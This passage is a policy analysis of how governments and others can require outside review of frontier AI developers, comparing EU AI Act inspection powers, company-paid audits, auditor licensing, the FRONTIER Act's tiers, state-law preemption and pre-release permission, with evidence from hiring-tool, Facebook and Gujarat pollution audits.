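Apollo will therefore have about 28 times as long as the August researchers had on site, and a narrower set of questions to answer. That may be enough to study selected training runs thoroughly, but it is very little time compared with the amount of work the developers do. Before her dismissal, Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition for slower development made up 8 to 10 percent of employees at frontier developers. If she was right, those companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, who also have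 thousands of agents working for them.

Recruiting more evaluators will be slow. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the developers during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with such contact would leave very few candidates.

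Larger teams would also give more outsiders access to secrets that attackers want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an organisation that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is an attractive target, and a serious leak from it would give both companies a reason to restrict access again.

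## Outside review required by law

No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep outside evaluators in their offices. A government that wants review to continue even when developers dislike it can inspect them itself, make them hire private auditors, license those auditors, or forbid developers to release a model without a regulator's permission. It can also combine these methods. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains two of them.

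| Method and example | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the company must show | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official inspection: EU AI Act | The European Commission | The public | Documents and, if asked, the model itself | Orders to fix, restrict or recall the model, and fines |
| Private audit: FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer | The developer | That it follows its own safety framework | A published report with redactions, and possibly a lawsuit |
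| Licensed auditor: FRONTIER Act, the largest developers | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | That its precautions are adequate | Recommendations, or an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Permission before release: US rules for the riskiest medical devices | The FDA | The public and the applicant, through fees | That the device is safe and effective | The company cannot sell the device |

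### Inspection by the European Commission

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has these powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code.
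- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is enough for a fine.

A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore owe 600 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

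Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act do not expressly let officials enter a company's offices or interview its staff. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission both powers over large online platforms, although people can decline an interview. The Commission could demand records of a decision such as OpenAI's to resume testing in July 2026, but it would first need some reason to suspect that the records mattered.

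Enforcement will probably be slow. The Commission has to give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company 120 million euros two years later. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in August 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

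The Code of Practice adds private review by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the Code's standards. It is also exempt if it searches early for evaluators and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

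The signatory chooses its evaluators. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so some signatories may be unable to find one. But a signatory could also cause its own search to fail by offering too little time or money.

### Government institutes that test by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ their own testers at public expense. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model.

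Voluntary testing has produced useful results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company has good reason to welcome findings like these, which improve its product at little cost. It has less reason to invite testers who might recommend delaying a release. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after releasing the model.

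Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that in 2026 President Trump signed an executive order "asking some artificial intelligence companies" to allow 30 days of federal review before they release frontier models. That is about 21 working days, enough to meet the AEF-1 guideline of 20. But the review is voluntary, so a company in a hurry could decline.

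### Audits that companies buy

American legislators have mostly preferred private audits. California's SB 1047 would have required them every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois passed SB 315, a law on frontier models, shortly before the first bipartisan federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It requires annual independent audits from 2028, so there are no results yet, but older laws in other fields give some idea of what to expect.

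New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

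If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool unless doing so breaks another law.

Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, and someone looking at a website cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

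The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

A frontier developer would find it harder to avoid an audit law without being noticed, because there are few such companies and thresholds for compute and revenue leave less room for interpretation than a phrase like "substantially assist". But an AI law could easily also lack any duty to act on a bad audit result.

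Facebook's privacy assessments failed in another way. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments. The firm's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users, possibly as many as 87 million of them. The assessments relied heavily on what Facebook's management said about its own controls.

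In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The assessor now has to gather and test its own evidence, and the FTC can remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking the revised order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had identified. This suggests that a reviewer who tests things directly finds more than one who collects assurances, though one company's experience cannot show which change mattered most. An AI audit that relied on a developer's summaries would repeat the earlier mistake of accepting assurances.

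### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to commission an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

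The old rules produced largely false reports. For particulate pollution, auditors under the old rules reported that 7 percent of readings exceeded the legal limit, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

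The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. The regulator could also close plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment. Making reports more honest would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody could act on them.

More official inspections are not always an effective substitute. In a related experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same researchers and a regulator more than doubled the chance that randomly selected plants would be inspected. Officials cited those plants for more violations but were no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was already using its local knowledge to visit the worst plants, so most of the extra visits went to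 less serious offenders.

Central payment is the part of the Gujarat system that would transfer to AI most easily. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 such audits.

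Koivula and Tlaie point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from it in consulting fees. A common fund would remove an auditor's direct dependence on the company it audits. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should help start the fund. Developers that contribute voluntarily could threaten to leave if they disliked the fund's choices, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

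Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of similar plants and many firms that could measure smoke. An AI auditor may understand biological weapons but not cybersecurity, and several of the best auditors already have commercial or personal ties to a developer. A regulator could still choose at random from a short list of qualified teams without conflicts of interest.

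Repeat checks work best when there are many results to check. If a second team re-examines a random 20 percent of an auditor's findings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has about an 89 percent chance that the team will examine at least one:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

An auditor who falsifies only the one conclusion that matters has a 20 percent chance of being caught. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator would do better to recheck every important conclusion. Some would be difficult to recheck. A technician can repeat a measurement of smoke, but two careful auditors may disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously. Developers would also have to keep the version of the model that the first auditor tested.

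### Licensing the auditors

A state can let developers choose their auditors but control who may do the work. Two California bills took this approach. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct, and limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries its model caused.

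That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. Certifiers could have competed for customers by being easy to satisfy, while injured people lost a way to claim compensation.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation under government-approved standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect financial auditors.

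The board shows both the value and the limits of this idea. Its staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46 percent of the audits they inspected in 2023, and in 39 percent of those they inspected in 2024. The board deliberately inspects some of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, its inspectors were finding serious faults two decades after it began, in a profession with detailed standards and long experience, both of which an AI audit board would lack at the start.

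### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers of developer:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
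- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework, register with the government and commission an annual audit.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

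The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The company and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the premises.

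The verification organisation has a harder job because it judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. A company could pass the annual audit by keeping weak promises, but the verification organisation should object to those promises. Its work also covers models that the company uses only internally.

The organisation reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether its response is adequate. If the organisation decides that new information invalidates an earlier conclusion, it must send a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

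The bill's standard is weaker than it first appears. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

On a simple calculation of averages, the model would pass by $40 billion. The company and its customers would receive most of the benefits, but anyone could suffer the damage. A verification organisation might reject this reasoning, but the definition would give the company a good argument for it.

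The bill also does not directly require a company to carry out the recommendations. A company can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation if it refuses access, fails to respond or misrepresents what it has done, but openly rejecting a recommendation would apparently not be a violation. The new official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could require companies to carry out recommendations.

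In the worst cases, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The bill provides no measure stronger than a recommendation but weaker than a suspension, so a serious but not imminent danger might lead to neither a fix nor a suspension.

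Unlike the Gujarat system, the bill has no random assignment or central payment. The developer hires the verification organisation and could presumably replace it with another licensed one. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which is a form of repeat check. This power would be much more valuable if the Under Secretary used it routinely, with a different organisation each time.

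An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This discourages organisations from ignoring faults, but also encourages them to list every conceivable one. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Losing its licence is therefore almost the only penalty an organisation faces for carelessness.

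All of this depends on an office that does not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another forum post, criticises the bill for doing so little to establish it. The bill provides for the Under Secretary's appointment within a definition, and the fees it charges developers fund only the register. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that an earlier draft gave the licensing work to CAISI, which already employs people who test models.

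### The dispute over state laws

That earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have blocked many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Technology companies have long wanted federal law to override state laws, which is called preemption, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year version from a budget bill.

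The Trump administration has opposed some state laws directly. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that resembled California's SB 53. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

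Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal safety framework yet but harmful overall because of its preemption of state law. The July bill narrowed the preemption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still protect children, regulate how organisations use AI and apply their general laws. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill could therefore end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

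Timing was a separate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that certified assessors and suitable testing methods did not yet exist, so Congress might remove state laws before it had anything to replace them with. The July bill could still have this effect. The rules for licensing are due 180 days after enactment, and developers have a year to hire a verification organisation after the first one with room for clients gets its licence. If licensing took six months, the duty could begin two years after enactment:

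6 months + 6 months + 12 months = 24 months

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the auditing institute AVERI, which Miles Brundage leads, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. AVERI also asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements were ready.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report, the revision would also require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

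Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His group estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own forecast. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the reply of Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

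A single standard has advantages for audits in particular. Without one, several states could send different auditors to examine the same training run, which would cost more and expose more secrets, though states could avoid this by accepting one another's audits. Trahan's approach would also lead to disputes over which law protects people more. For example, a state might require one audit a year with full publication, while federal law required two with redactions.

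By early December 2026, neither version had become law. The original bill went to House committees in July and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless Congress passes it first. OpenAI supports parts of it, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but their 56 senators are fewer than the 60 usually needed to end debate, and they could not override a presidential veto alone. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

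### Permission before release

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework on 7 October for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for these systems, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the standards before releasing a model. Government and outside experts would also test systems continuously.

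In December the proposal was still a framework rather than a bill. The published outline left open who would choose or pay the auditors, and whether a failed audit would automatically block a release. Because the Democrats won in November, Cantwell could chair the committee in the new Congress and answer these questions in legislation.

China already requires something close to permission for generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence opinion. Since August 2023, companies offering them have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors put at least 1,000 sampled questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, but officials can run their own tests before they accept the filing.

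Hundreds of services have passed China's test, so checks before release need not stop an industry. But much of the test concerns political content that the government forbids, and it is easier to judge whether an answer breaks a censorship rule than whether a model could help build a weapon. The test also shows how a government can use a licence to control what people read.

A developer that needs permission before releasing a model loses money while it waits, so it has a reason to cooperate quickly. An audit after release gives the developer a reason to delay, because it earns money while the auditor waits for documents. But a rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Requiring permission for every update would also be unworkable if a developer retrains its model several times a day.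 A regulator would have to approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices.

### Small firms and everyday harms

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In a paper she co-wrote in September, she also warned that companies may capture the review system, and that review could create "regulatory moats" protecting large firms from new competitors.

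Audit fees alone are unlikely to keep new competitors out under the FRONTIER Act. A developer reaches the middle tier only after spending $1 billion over three years. Three basic audits at $300,000 to $600,000 each would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, or less than 0.2 percent of that sum. But if auditors learned their methods at the largest developers, they might treat those companies' practices as the only correct ones, and a newcomer with a different design could struggle to pass an audit.

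The bill also allows officials to raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not to lower them. This protects small firms from a gradual expansion of the rules, but officials would be unable to apply the bill to a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The European Commission has that power under the EU AI Act.

CDT's paper argues that industry proposals for outside review mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. The FRONTIER Act fits this description because it defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, by the harm done in a single incident. That definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate households, or a hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of women.

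One auditor cannot easily cover all of these harms. Finding bias in hiring requires data about applicants, while assessing whether a system could help someone make biological weapons requires specialists and secret material. Cantwell's framework deals with these harms separately. For decisions about jobs, health care and credit, it adds human oversight and a way for people to challenge the outcome. A rejected job applicant who could demand the reasons would not have to rely on the employer to admit that its software needed an audit.
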